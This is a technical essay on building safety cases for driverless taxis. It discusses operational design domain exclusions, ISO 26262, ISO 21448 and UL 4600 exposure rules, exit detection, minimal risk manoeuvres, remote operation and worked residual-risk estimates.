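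ISO also warns against describing situations in too much detail. Suppose a company divides "snow" into ten equally common situations by street type and time of day. Each is ten times rarer than snow as a whole, so each drops one exposure class, and a hazard that would have rated C now appears ten times as a B, even though the taxis spend as much time in snow as before. To avoid this, ISO recommends grouping similar situations. It accepts low ratings for genuine coincidences, such as a fault in the high-voltage system of a car that has crashed, is lying partly in water and has exposed wiring.

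Engineers also have to rate each hazard as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, including any they plan to add. If the runtime monitor is part of the system under analysis, the company cannot rate snow E0 because the monitor keeps taxis out of it. It has to rate the hazard first and then show that the monitor is good enough for that rating. Measures outside the system, such as a dispatcher who cancels bookings when the forecast is bad, may count toward the rating if they are available and sufficiently independent.

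Even a careful exposure rating is too narrow a basis for deciding which hazards a driverless fleet may set aside. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes ISO 26262's definition of exposure: being in a situation that can be hazardous "if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". The rating covers only how likely the situation is, but the harm that ISO 26262 deals with also requires a failure. For example, a taxi might spend two hours a year on flooded streets and have a brake controller that fails once in ten million hours. If floods do not cause the failure, the two will coincide about once in five million years, even though flooded streets are too common for E0. But a taxi that cannot recognise deep water may drive into it every time it meets a flood, without any failure.

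An engineer who concluded from a low exposure class in the brake analysis that floods need little attention would therefore miss the more frequent danger. The problem grows with fleet size, because ISO tells engineers to ignore the number of vehicles when they estimate exposure. This rule stops a manufacturer from claiming low exposure because few cars carry the system, but it also gives a fleet of 20,000 taxis the same rating as a single taxi, although the fleet will meet a rare situation far more often.

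### Hazards without a fault, and foreseeable misuse

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed. In Koopman and Widen's summary of its main terms, a functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do, and a triggering condition is the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour. For the taxi, the insufficiency is a braking distance that grows from 16 to 36 metres on snow, and the triggering condition is snow.

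Snow can still be a triggering condition after it is excluded from the ODD, but the way engineers build their scenarios can hide it. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) builds scenarios by taking the ODD and adding one potential triggering condition at a time. One hazard it identifies is a collision because the vehicle could not brake fully before an obstacle. If the taxi company added only weather conditions that its ODD allows, it would never test that hazard on snow, so it has to deliberately add conditions from outside its ODD. Adding conditions one at a time makes causes easier to trace but misses combinations such as snow and a broken street light.

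ISO 21448 also covers misuse of the vehicle. It defines a system as insufficient if it cannot prevent, or detect and mitigate, "reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse". For malfunctions, ISO 26262 similarly requires engineers to consider situations in which people use the vehicle incorrectly in reasonably foreseeable ways. The scope of UL 4600 also includes foreseeable misuse and abuse. A company therefore cannot set aside a hazard just because its instructions forbid the use that causes it. For example, if a dispatcher under pressure might send taxis out despite a snow forecast, the safety case has to address that even though the company's rules forbid it.

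ISO 21448 gives less guidance on deciding which conditions are too rare to matter. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* criticises the standard for keeping the older definition of exposure, which refers to a failure, and for adding a risk factor, "occurrence", without defining it. Developers who want to exclude a condition as too rare will have to define and defend their own measure.

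### Whether safety stops at the boundary

These rules reflect a disagreement about what a safety case is for. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins state the classical view that developers can demonstrate safety only in a defined context, whether or not the system is autonomous. The familiar definition of a safety case likewise covers only a "given environment". Nobody can test a taxi in every environment, and regulators can use a stated context to see what the evidence covers.

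The view also affects how engineers look for hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, suggest that developers could first assess whether the ODD is valid and complete, and then analyse hazards within it. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes a project in which experts used the ODD and a list of possible malfunctions to identify hazardous scenarios. If the ODD excludes snow, engineers who follow such a procedure strictly have no step at which to consider it. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) avoids this gap by including operation outside the system's boundaries, such as its weather limits, among the possible triggers of a hazard.

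Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think the classical definition no longer works. It always depended on someone to keep the system within its limits, such as a pilot who decides not to fly in a storm. Without a driver, that job falls to the vehicle by default. They conclude that enforcing the ODD "must be within the scope of a relevant definition of safety". Their proposed definition of a safety case drops the "given environment" and requires a sound argument that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. Developers could still assign enforcement to human operators where appropriate.

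The unforecast snowfall is a fair test of both positions. If a taxi meets snow, does not slow down and hits a pedestrian, then on the classical view, taken literally, nothing in the safety case was wrong. That is hard to accept, because the safety case is meant to help people decide whether to allow taxis on the street. Osborne and Hawkins themselves recognize the difficulty, pointing out that traditional systems rely on a human to react safely to the unexpected, and that developers of autonomous systems need to be more confident that they have understood every hazardous scenario beforehand.

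Koopman and Widen's position works well for the snowfall but can be too demanding. They write that acceptable safety must be assured "regardless of the real-world environment", but nobody can show that a taxi would be safe in an earthquake that opens the road beneath it. They also acknowledge that a vehicle may be unable to recognise something missing from its training. For example, if the data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. A vehicle can't enforce a limit that it can't detect. Their demand is more sensibly read as they explain it elsewhere in the paper, that the vehicle has to "react in some reasonable way" when it ends up outside its limits.

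On that reading, the two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Hawkins and colleagues quote the classical definition but also require a separate claim about safety outside the domain. UL 4600 also keeps the "given environment", but its requirement to justify exclusions removes most of the difference. The remaining dispute is about incentives. Koopman and Widen expect companies that care mainly about compliance to interpret a definition in whatever way costs least, so they want the definition itself to include the duty to justify exclusions. They are probably right about the companies. The wording matters less for safety case authors who already accept that duty. They should limit the claim of full service to the ODD and include in the safety case whatever keeps the vehicle inside the ODD or protects people when it leaves.

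### Three groups of hazards

Engineers can combine these rules to sort hazards, though no standard prescribes this method. For each hazard, they first ask whether it can arise in the deployment area. If it can, they ask whether the taxi would eliminate it by noticing the excluded condition at once and stopping correctly.

| Group | Example for the taxi company | What the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
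| Impossible in the deployment area | A train hits a taxi on a level crossing, in a city without railways | A recorded reason, with evidence and the changes that would reopen the question |
| Excluded from service, kept in the safety case | A taxi cannot stop for a pedestrian on snow | Arguments that taxis usually stay out of snow, notice it and stop safely, and that the remaining risk is acceptable |
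| Never excludable | Another driver runs into a taxi that has stopped in its lane | The same analysis as for any hazard in normal service |

Only hazards in the top row may be set aside, and the reason must be a fact about the place, such as the absence of railway tracks. ISO's E0 class would allow engineers to extend this group to "incredible" situations as well as impossible ones, but they should be wary of short records. If a city has had no snow for 30 winters, the chance of snow in any one winter could still be nearly one in ten, assuming that chance is the same and independent each winter. (At one in ten, 30 snowless winters in a row would happen about 4% of the time.) A tropical climate is a stronger reason to exclude snow than a lack of recorded snowfall. The record of each exclusion should also name what would make it out of date, such as a plan to build a tram line.

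Most hazards from excluded conditions belong in the middle row. Refusing service reduces the time that taxis spend in the condition, and if they encounter it anyway, a good response ends the hazard. Examples include UL's snow and unpaved-road cases, and the hazard of driving into floodwater if the taxi can recognise the water and stop before reaching it.

A hazard belongs in the bottom row if stopping the vehicle causes it or fails to remove it. At a fire, a robotaxi that stops in the road may block the fire engine. Koopman and Widen report that the San Francisco Fire Department counted 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Nobody definitively showed that any of the reported interference harmed a person, but delaying or distracting emergency crews is itself a risk. The bottom row also includes pedestrians who step out without looking, because the ODD cannot keep them off city streets.

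One condition can therefore appear in more than one row. In snow, a taxi may be unable to brake in time, which belongs in the middle row, or a sliding car may hit a stopped taxi from behind, which belongs in the bottom row. Sorting by hazard takes longer than sorting by condition, but it matches how people get hurt. A company that sorted by condition would mark snow as excluded and could overlook the second hazard.

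Unforeseen hazards do not appear in any row, so protection against them has to come from limits defined by a hazard's effect, such as minimum visibility, and from work on the York guidance's general claim about safety outside the domain.

### Faults at the edge of the domain

The same questions apply to faults, which are more tempting to set aside because a fault can look harmless as long as the taxi stays within its ODD.

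Suppose the taxi's wheel-slip control has a software defect that appears only on surfaces more slippery than wet asphalt. The brakes work correctly on every street in the ODD, but if snow begins to fall during a trip, the taxi will need this function to stop. The defect belongs in the middle row, with the hazard it aggravates. In ISO's scheme, even if snow rates only E1, a brake defect that could kill someone and that nobody could control scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, which still gives level A. The company could set the defect aside only if no ODD exit would ever require the function, or if the deployment area had no surface that slippery, whether from snow, ice or spilled diesel.

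Conditions outside the ODD can also cause faults. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of cold, which can make surfaces hazardous to touch and also impair a computer's performance. This undermines the earlier calculation for brakes that fail in a flood, which assumed that floods and brake failures are independent. If water gets into the brake controller, the taxi may be unable to stop for the flood.

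A fault caused by a condition outside the ODD may outlast that condition. A taxi might drive through deep water on Monday and lose its brakes on a dry street on Thursday because a connector has corroded. That hazard is inside the ODD, so no exclusion covers it. The safety case has to include an inspection after any trip through water, or explain why none is necessary. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to consider the conditions under which each component may fail or deteriorate. They accept tighter operating limits as one possible remedy, alongside design changes and new safety requirements. A tighter limit would reduce the number of taxis that drive through deep water, but it would not prevent brake failure in a taxi whose connector had already corroded.

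A safety case can never exclude a fault in the runtime monitor. Suppose the taxi's rain sensor sticks at 2 mm/h. The taxi would treat a lost signal as an ODD exit, but it accepts this reading because it is plausible. Nothing happens for weeks because the weather is fine. Then, in a cloudburst, the monitor still shows light rain and the taxi carries on at 40 km/h. The fault began inside the ODD, and it disables the rain limit on which the company's other arguments depend.

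Which standard applies depends on the cause. A stuck sensor is a malfunction and falls under ISO 26262. A sensor that works as designed but reads wet snow as light rain falls under ISO 21448. The company has to analyse both, because a pedestrian on the crossing is in the same danger either way. Hawkins and colleagues advise that a monitor should be independent of the components it checks, though they allow it to use the same inputs. Sharing inputs needs care, because if the cameras that look for pedestrians also measure visibility, dirt on the lenses can hide a pedestrian and also prevent the taxi from detecting that it can no longer see.

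## Showing that the vehicle stays out, notices an exit and stops safely

For an excluded condition such as snow, the taxi company has to argue that its taxis usually stay out of it, notice when they have entered it, and then stop safely. Success at one of these does not make up for failure at another. A taxi that recognises snow perfectly may still stop just past a bend, where the next driver cannot see it in time.

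### Four ways of staying inside

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020) treats a safety case as incomplete until it shows that the ADS will not leave its ODD, and proposes four generic strategies for showing this. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish project behind that paper, spells them out:

- Engineers can build the limit into the vehicle. Warg's example is a top speed of 60 km/h, which the ADS can guarantee without checking anything during the trip.
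- The ADS can check a condition before it accepts a trip, and take control only if the condition holds.
- Developers can define a condition statically, before any trip begins. A taxi company does this when it lists the streets its taxis may use.
- The vehicle can measure a condition with its sensors during the trip.

The right strategy depends mostly on who controls the condition and how fast it can change. A company controls the speed of its own taxis completely, but a street can change overnight and the weather within minutes. For the taxi company, the strategies lead to these practical measures:

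| Measure | Strategy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | Built into the vehicle | The taxi's own speed | Everything outside the taxi |
| Geofence and map | Defined before any trip | Excluded roads, tunnels and steep hills | Streets that have changed since the last map update |
| Forecast and trip check | Checked before the trip | Widespread bad weather, announced closures | Local showers, burst water mains, anything that starts after departure |
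| Fleet withdrawal | The trip check, repeated for taxis already out | Conditions that approach slowly, such as a snow front | Sudden changes, and taxis that cannot get back in time |
| Sensors on the taxi | Measured during the trip | Conditions at the taxi or just ahead of it | Conditions that look alike to the sensors, such as deep and shallow water |

A geofence works only as well as the taxi's estimate of its own position. If that estimate can be wrong by up to 3 metres, and the taxi needs 16 metres to stop on a wet street, the boundary has to be at least 19 metres before the excluded road.

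Forecasts leave a risk that the company can estimate. Suppose it runs its taxis whenever the chance of snow is 10% or less, and a winter has 20 evenings on which the forecast gives exactly 10%. If the forecasts are accurate on average, it will snow on about two of those evenings while the taxis are on the road. The company can lower its limit to 5%, but then it loses business on many snow-free evenings.

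To withdraw its fleet before snow arrives, the company needs a forecast and enough time to bring the taxis in. If the depot can take in one taxi every 15 seconds, 200 taxis need 50 minutes. If the snow front moves at 30 km/h, the company has to start the recall when the snow is at least 25 km away.

An authority can also withdraw a whole fleet for a season. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a vehicle that cannot handle snow but is allowed to use a German motorway in summer, when snow is very unlikely. In winter it may have to stay off the road. Even in summer, they rely on the vehicle to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if it snows.

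No combination of these measures keeps every taxi inside its ODD. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, reuse the four strategies to support the claim that the ADS "remains within its ODD during operations". Much of their argument depends on this claim, because their ADS chooses its speed and gaps using models of how often dangerous events occur, and those models are valid only inside the ODD. However, they accept that the vehicle may fail to predict an exit and that some risk will always remain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) gives a more basic reason: almost anything can happen in open traffic, so developers' assumptions about where the boundaries lie may be wrong.

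Taken literally, the claim that the ADS remains in its ODD becomes false with the first unforecast snowfall. The taxi company would do better to claim a rate, such as no more than 80 vehicle-hours in snow each winter, and argue separately about what its taxis do during those hours.

### From a snowflake to a stop

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, want developers to prevent ODD exits but consider some inevitable, because nobody can fully specify the environment in advance. The top claim of their safety argument is therefore that a vehicle causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. They set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws it as a tree where each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence.

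Their example is a fleet of automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim rests on three others:

- the truck correctly classifies the conditions around it, which means determining both the type of road and the amount of snowfall;
- it compares those conditions with the permitted ones and correctly decides whether an exit has occurred;
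- the decision that an exit has occurred actually starts the minimal risk manoeuvre.

The general template that Loba and colleagues started from lacked the claim about starting the manoeuvre. They added it for the trucks and say that such a gap calls for a correction to the template itself. A vehicle can detect that it is outside its ODD and still not act. For example, if the taxi company's software flags snow and then waits for a remote operator to confirm, the taxi keeps travelling at 40 km/h during the wait, even though it has classified the conditions correctly and made the right decision. The claim is easy to omit because readers naturally assume that the vehicle will act once it detects the exit.

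The decision step can also go wrong. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) traced the hazards of a self-parking car to measurable conditions, such as fog, rain and lighting, and used simulated trips to learn more precise limits in the form of if-then rules. Some of their sample rules overlap, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain can satisfy both a rule that places it inside the ODD and one that places it outside. Engineers need to find such conflicts before a monitor applies the rules on the road.

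Because all three steps have to work, their failure rates add up. Suppose a taxi classifies settled snow correctly 98% of the time, and the decision and the start of the manoeuvre each succeed 99.9% of the time. All three steps then succeed about 97.8% of the time, so if snow catches 200 taxis, about four keep driving as before. Nearly all of the risk comes from classification, so the company should focus on improving it.

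That average can mislead because all 200 taxis run the same software in the same snow. If the software misclassifies a particular kind of wet snow as rain, every taxi may keep driving that evening. The company therefore needs test results for different kinds of snow as well as an overall success rate.

Loba and colleagues suggest checking the argument in service by measuring how often the trucks fail to detect snowfall and how often a minimal risk manoeuvre reaches a minimal risk condition. The manoeuvres are easy to count, but a truck that fails to detect snow does not record it, so an operator has to find missed snowfalls by comparing the trucks' logs with weather station data or recorded video.

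With a perfect score on both figures, a truck could still stop in a live lane. It would have reached a minimal risk condition and would count as a success, even if another vehicle then ran into it. The example is deliberately small, but a full safety case must also claim that the vehicle stops somewhere suitable.

### An unfamiliar input is not the same as an ODD exit

Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data, seems at first sight to offer a general way of noticing exits, including exits into conditions that nobody listed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, help to show what it can and cannot do. They distinguish:

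- the world, meaning everything the system could possibly meet;
- the ODD, the part of the world in which developers have to show that the system is safe;
- the model's approximation of the ODD, which it learns from its training data;
- gaps inside that approximation, where the model makes mistakes because of its structure or the way engineers trained it.

Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never learn it if only a few training images include it. The model may also fail to learn a more common sign if engineers tune the training for the best overall score. The car may misread all three signs, but only the Chinese sign shows that the car has left its ODD.

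Hodge and colleagues also describe covariate shift, a common reason why a model's inputs become unfamiliar. The probability of meeting an input x, written p(x), changes, while the probability that x has the label y, written p(y|x), stays the same. For instance, engineers might train a camera system on daytime images and then use it at night, when most images are dark but the correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged. Heavier rain or fog than the designers expected can cause a covariate shift, and may well take the vehicle outside its ODD. A blurred camera on a sunny day can also cause one, but this is a fault inside the ODD.

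The survey assigns out-of-distribution detection the job of recognising when a system leaves its ODD. That asks too much of it, because an input can be familiar outside the ODD and unfamiliar within it:

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the perception software | A dry street in daylight | An excluded street that looks like any other, or snow, if the training images included snow |
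| Unfamiliar to the perception software | A pedestrian in a carnival costume | Thick smoke across the road |

If the taxi company bought training images from a country with long winters, its software would recognise pedestrians on snowy streets, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm in snow. The taxi would still take longer to stop, so it would still have to slow down and end the trip. The detector's limits are even clearer on an excluded street that looks like any other, where only the map can show that the taxi should not be there.

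The taxi should respond differently to the carnival costume. It is where it should be, its brakes work as expected on that road, and it can often deal with the uncertainty by slowing down and giving the unknown object more room. If it ended the trip each time it saw something new, it would rarely get across a city during a street festival.

A vehicle therefore needs explicit checks of its ODD limits as well as a measure of how far to trust its perception. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine both in a Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as observations arrive. The network takes in uncertainty about the trained model, its data and the surroundings, and estimates how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly, with a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. The taxi company could use this score to choose a speed, but should not let a high score override a limit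 on snow, because the score doesn't measure whether the car can brake safely.

### What misses and false alarms cost

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer exits but also stops more taxis that are in no danger. The taxi company's 200 taxis make 4,000 trips a day. Suppose one trip in 2,000 includes an ODD exit, so that there are two exits a day, and that the company can choose between two settings:

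| Setting | Exits missed | False alarms on other trips | Missed exits | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 1% | One every 50 days | 40 a day |
| Less sensitive | 10% | 0.1% | One every 5 days | 4 a day |

Even on the less sensitive setting, two-thirds of all stops are needless because exits are rare. The sensitive setting prevents 0.18 missed exits a day but causes 36 extra stops. It is safer only if a missed exit does, on average, more than 200 times as much harm as a needless stop.

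The harm from a needless stop or an unnoticed exit depends on where it happens. A needless stop in a quiet side street mostly delays the passenger, but on a fast road it may cause a serious crash. An unnoticed exit is worse near a school than on an empty industrial estate. The company can therefore use different settings on different streets, provided it has evidence for each.

If the taxi is unsure whether the road ahead is snowy or merely wet, it can also slow from 40 to 25 km/h while it gathers more readings. This delays the trip slightly, but at that speed the taxi needs only about 16 metres to stop even on snow, well within the 30 metres at which it can count on seeing a pedestrian. Slowing down helps less with standing water, because the taxi could still drive into deep water at low speed.

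### After an unnoticed exit

Brettin and colleagues examine what can happen when a monitor fails to detect that the vehicle is leaving its ODD. If the ADS detects that it is approaching the limit, it can begin a minimal risk manoeuvre while still in conditions it was designed for. If the ADS does not detect the limit and crosses it, the vehicle may drive on for some time without trouble. But if something then fails, no system on board is designed to stop the vehicle in those conditions. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, in which stopping safely could be a matter of luck.

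For example, a taxi might enter thick fog without detecting it and be driving slowly behind another car when its laser scanner fails. In clear air the taxi would use its cameras to find the kerb and pull over, but in the fog the cameras don't show the kerb. The engineers tested this response only in good visibility, so nobody knows what the taxi will do.

Brettin and colleagues focus mainly on faults and lost connections, but an unnoticed exit can be dangerous without either. On snow, for example, the taxi's normal speed is too high for it to brake safely.

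Their account also assumes that the vehicle can sense the limit of its ODD before reaching it. A truck approaching roadworks can do this, and in Warg's truck example the ADS checks that the vehicle is inside its ODD and will remain there. But a taxi cannot predict a burst water main, so by the time it recognises the water it is already outside its ODD and has to stop there. The safety case therefore needs evidence about stopping in conditions outside the ODD as well as inside it.

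A vehicle driving close to a limit may leave and re-enter its ODD many times, perhaps without detecting the changes. Brettin and colleagues give the example of humidity that stays close to 90% when the vehicle's ODD excludes humidity of 90% or more. They leave the solution to future work in control engineering.

Household thermostats avoid a similar problem by switching on and off at different temperatures, which is called hysteresis. The taxi company could end trips when rain exceeds 7.6 mm/h and allow new ones only after rain has stayed below 5 mm/h for ten minutes. The drawback is that taxis stand idle in some weather they can handle. Hysteresis also doesn't correct for measurement error, so if the rain sensor can be wrong by 1 mm/h, the company should end trips at a reading of 6.6 mm/h.

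### Why a stop is safe only in its surroundings

Substantial risk can remain both in a minimal risk condition and during the manoeuvre that leads to it. Brettin and colleagues argue that braking without analysing the vehicle's surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. In an earlier simulation study, several of them considered a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged this unsafe under their assumptions, and report that a rear-end collision is likely even if the car brakes no harder than a human driver would.

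Suppose the taxi brakes from 40 km/h at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The driver behind covers 16.7 metres before braking, so the vehicles collide if the gap is smaller than that. If the taxi instead brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the driver behind still brakes at 6, a gap of about 3.4 metres is enough. However, the taxi then travels 31 metres while braking instead of 10, so braking gently is a poor choice if there is a pedestrian or deep water ahead.

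On snow, the same gentle braking loses its advantage, because if neither vehicle can brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind again needs a gap of 16.7 metres. A stopping manoeuvre shown to be safe on a dry street may therefore be unsafe in the excluded condition that requires the stop.

Once the taxi has stopped, the danger depends on where it is. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition refers only to the risk of a crash, so a taxi can meet it in water that is still rising. If the water rises 2 centimetres a minute and reaches the taxi's electrical connectors at 30 centimetres, the passenger has 15 minutes before the doors may stop working. In that case, reversing out early would be safer, if the taxi can confirm that the street behind it is dry.

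A stopped taxi that blocks a fire engine keeps the crew from reaching the building, even if the passenger is safe and a crash is unlikely. Engineers who judge a stop only by its effect on the taxi and nearby traffic will miss this harm. UL 4600's argument that occasional in-lane stops in snow are acceptable because snow is rare would not apply to fires, because a single stop in the wrong place could lead to deaths.

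The company therefore has to show that a taxi can choose a suitable place to stop in poor conditions and with imperfect sensors. It can survey parking bays, wide verges and side streets in good weather and store them on the map, so that during a trip the taxi can keep track of the nearest place it could reach. The taxi still has to check that the place is empty and free of water, and the safety case needs a next-best option for when it is not. The company should also work out how far apart these places are. If a taxi may have to drive 400 metres over snow at 20 km/h to reach one, it could spend 72 seconds on the road after recognising the exit, and those seconds count towards its exposure.

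### Shrinking the domain instead of stopping

A vehicle that has lost only part of its ability does not always have to stop. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) lists two responses for a vehicle that can no longer meet the requirements of its ODD, which are to reduce what it does or to move to a minimal risk condition. Mut, Sauter and colleagues develop the first option in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, a short proposal from the German Aerospace Center.

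They object that under the usual concept a vehicle is either inside or outside its ODD, with nothing in between for a vehicle that is partly impaired. Their example is a partial brake fault that lengthens the braking distance. The vehicle looks for a smaller set of conditions in which it can still drive safely, for instance by lowering its top speed or increasing its distance from other traffic. It carries on within that set if it finds one, and otherwise may still have to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

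Suppose a fault cuts the taxi's braking on a wet street from 6 to 3 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, its stopping distance grows from 16 metres to 26, so it would stop only 4 metres short of a pedestrian detected 30 metres away. If the taxi slows to 30 km/h, it can again stop in about 16 metres. It can then drive to a safe parking place or a depot, where it is less of a danger than in a live lane.

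Brettin and colleagues describe two similar ideas that have been around for some years. Colwell and colleagues proposed a restricted operational domain, in which a vehicle keeps driving under tighter limits after a sensor failure shortens its detection range. Koopman and colleagues proposed splitting an ODD into many small ones, each with its own driving behaviour, so that a vehicle drives more slowly and carefully on ice.

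Mut and colleagues give no test results, and their proposal deals with faults in the vehicle rather than changes outside it. It can't be extended to let the taxi drive on through snow at a lower speed, because a reduced domain has to be a part of the ODD for which the company has evidence, and the company's ODD contains no snow at any speed. If the company has evidence that its taxis can work safely in snow at 20 km/h, it can add slow driving in snow to the ODD, where an assessor can examine it.

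A vehicle's ability to adapt while it is moving is also limited. Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* compares driverless vehicles with German drivers, who learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h and instinctively leave more room when it rains. A driverless vehicle follows its safety model. Fraunhofer warns that adapting this behaviour during a trip may not always be possible, or enough to offset the higher risk. For example, if a taxi tries to lengthen its gap in dense traffic, other drivers may keep moving into the gap.

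Shrinking the ODD can itself cause an exit. If a taxi's brakes weaken while it is halfway down a steep street, that street may no longer be inside the ODD. The safety case has to cover the change from full to reduced operation as well as the driving that follows.

### What remote staff can add

Many developers rely on people in a control centre to help vehicles in difficulty. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice and the ADS keeps driving, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. Either could in principle help a taxi that has left its ODD.

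Brettin and colleagues use roadworks to explain the difficulty. A remote operator is guiding an automated vehicle through a construction site that it cannot handle alone, and halfway through the connection fails. The ADS then has to stop the vehicle among the construction workers. But the vehicle needed an operator because its engineers had not designed the ADS for construction sites. Brettin and colleagues note that some would call this reliance on the ADS a paradox.

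Installing several network links does not fully solve the problem, because the manufacturer does not control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Brettin and colleagues therefore want developers to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without any connection, and they suggest a dedicated system for this. ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the ADS itself.

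Their rule removes much of the commercial appeal of remote operation, because an operator can no longer take a vehicle where the ADS cannot go. The dedicated system is also hard to build, and they acknowledge that it would in effect be a Level 4 system. The paper offers a concept and a worked example but no road test, and one of its four authors works for Vay, which operates remotely driven vehicles. The rule is still sound for a safety case because it lets engineers treat a lost connection as an expected event with a planned response, instead of having to prove that it will almost never happen.

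Handing over control brings risks of its own. Warg describes three hazards when control passes between an ADS and a human user:

- each may have a different belief about who is driving;
- either may have to take over without being prepared and able to drive;
- the handover may drag on for so long that the driving suffers.

If a taxi travelling at 40 km/h first recognises a hazard 30 metres ahead, it will reach it in 2.7 seconds. A remote operator who has been looking at another taxi cannot understand the scene and respond in that time, so the safety case should not count remote staff as a safeguard against such a crash.

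Staff can do more when time is less pressing. They can close streets on the map after a police announcement, recall taxis before a storm and cancel bookings. If a taxi has slowed down but still cannot reliably assess the road surface, they can look at its camera images and advise it. After a stop, they can talk to the passenger and warn the emergency services. They can also help the taxi reach a better place, as long as it can stop by itself if the connection drops. Under German rules, as Brettin and colleagues describe them, a driverless vehicle must likewise put itself into a minimal-risk state when it reaches the limits of its operating range, and a remote operator then assesses the situation.

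Brettin and colleagues leave open the possibility of exceptions in natural disasters, war zones and other emergencies, when driving outside every defined domain might save a life, but they say these cases need further evaluation. A company may reasonably plan for such a rescue, but it cannot use that possibility as evidence that its ordinary taxi service is safe.

The amount of credit also depends on how many people are on duty. Suppose the taxi company has ten operators and each stopped taxi needs three minutes of attention. A single stopped taxi gets help almost immediately. If snow stops all 200 taxis at once, the operators need an hour to deal with them, and the last taxis wait 57 minutes, possibly in live lanes. Mass stoppages of robotaxis have already happened in San Francisco. The average response time on ordinary days is a poor guide to delays in a mass stoppage, so the company has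 to test its control centre with the whole fleet stopped. It should also test with the network partly down, because a storm or power cut that stops the taxis can also disable the phone masts they use to call for help.

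## Estimating the risk that remains

However well the taxi company avoids snow, a few of its taxis will still drive in it. Some will stop in bad places, and some will not detect the snow. UL 4600's snow example allows for this if snow is rare enough, but checking that requires numbers. The company therefore needs to estimate its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all its measures for avoiding snow, detecting it and stopping.

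### From trips to harms

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which sets out a hazard analysis method for automated driving, splits the probability of a hazardous scenario into the probability of being in conditions where a mistake could lead to a crash and the probability of making that mistake in those conditions. An exclusion needs a finer split, because the company tries both to keep its taxis out of the excluded condition and to stop any that enter it.

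Suppose the company makes N trips a year, and a share p of them would meet snow if it took no precautions. Forecasts, cancelled bookings and recalls prevent a share a of those encounters, which leaves N × p × (1 − a) ODD exits. The taxis detect a share d of the exits and stop, and each stop harms someone with probability s. In the remaining exits the taxi drives on as usual, and each of these harms someone with probability u. Adding the two outcomes gives

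expected harms a year = N × p × (1 − a) × [d × s + (1 − d) × u]

A harm here is an event that injures someone, inside the taxi or outside it. "Expected" means the average over many years.

The invented company's 4,000 trips a day are too few to show the effect of scale, so N comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, or about 26 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. All the other inputs are illustrative and do not describe Waymo.

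| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Trips a year | 26 million |
| p | Chance that a trip would meet snow | 0.00002 (illustrative) |
| a | Share of encounters avoided beforehand | 0.9 (illustrative) |
| d | Share of exits detected | 0.95 (illustrative) |
| s | Harm per stop | 0.001 (illustrative) |
| u | Harm per undetected exit | 0.05 (illustrative) |

Without precautions, 520 trips a year would encounter snow. Avoidance reduces the number of trips that leave the operational design domain this way to 52. The taxis detect about 49 of these exits and stop, and the stops cause an expected 0.05 injuries a year. They miss two or three, which cause another 0.13. The total is about 0.18 injuries a year, or one every five or six years.

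Almost three-quarters of the risk comes from the few exits that the taxis miss. Raising d to 0.99 would cut the total to about 0.08, while halving s would cut it only to about 0.15. On these figures, the company should improve detection before it looks for better stopping places, but this depends on the guess that a missed exit is 50 times as dangerous as a stop.

The company also has to decide what level of risk is tolerable. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate for each level of severity that no type of scenario may exceed. To apply it, the company would need separate values of s and u for minor, serious and fatal injuries. It would also need a limit on the total across all types of scenario, so that it could not gain extra allowances by splitting snow into more types.

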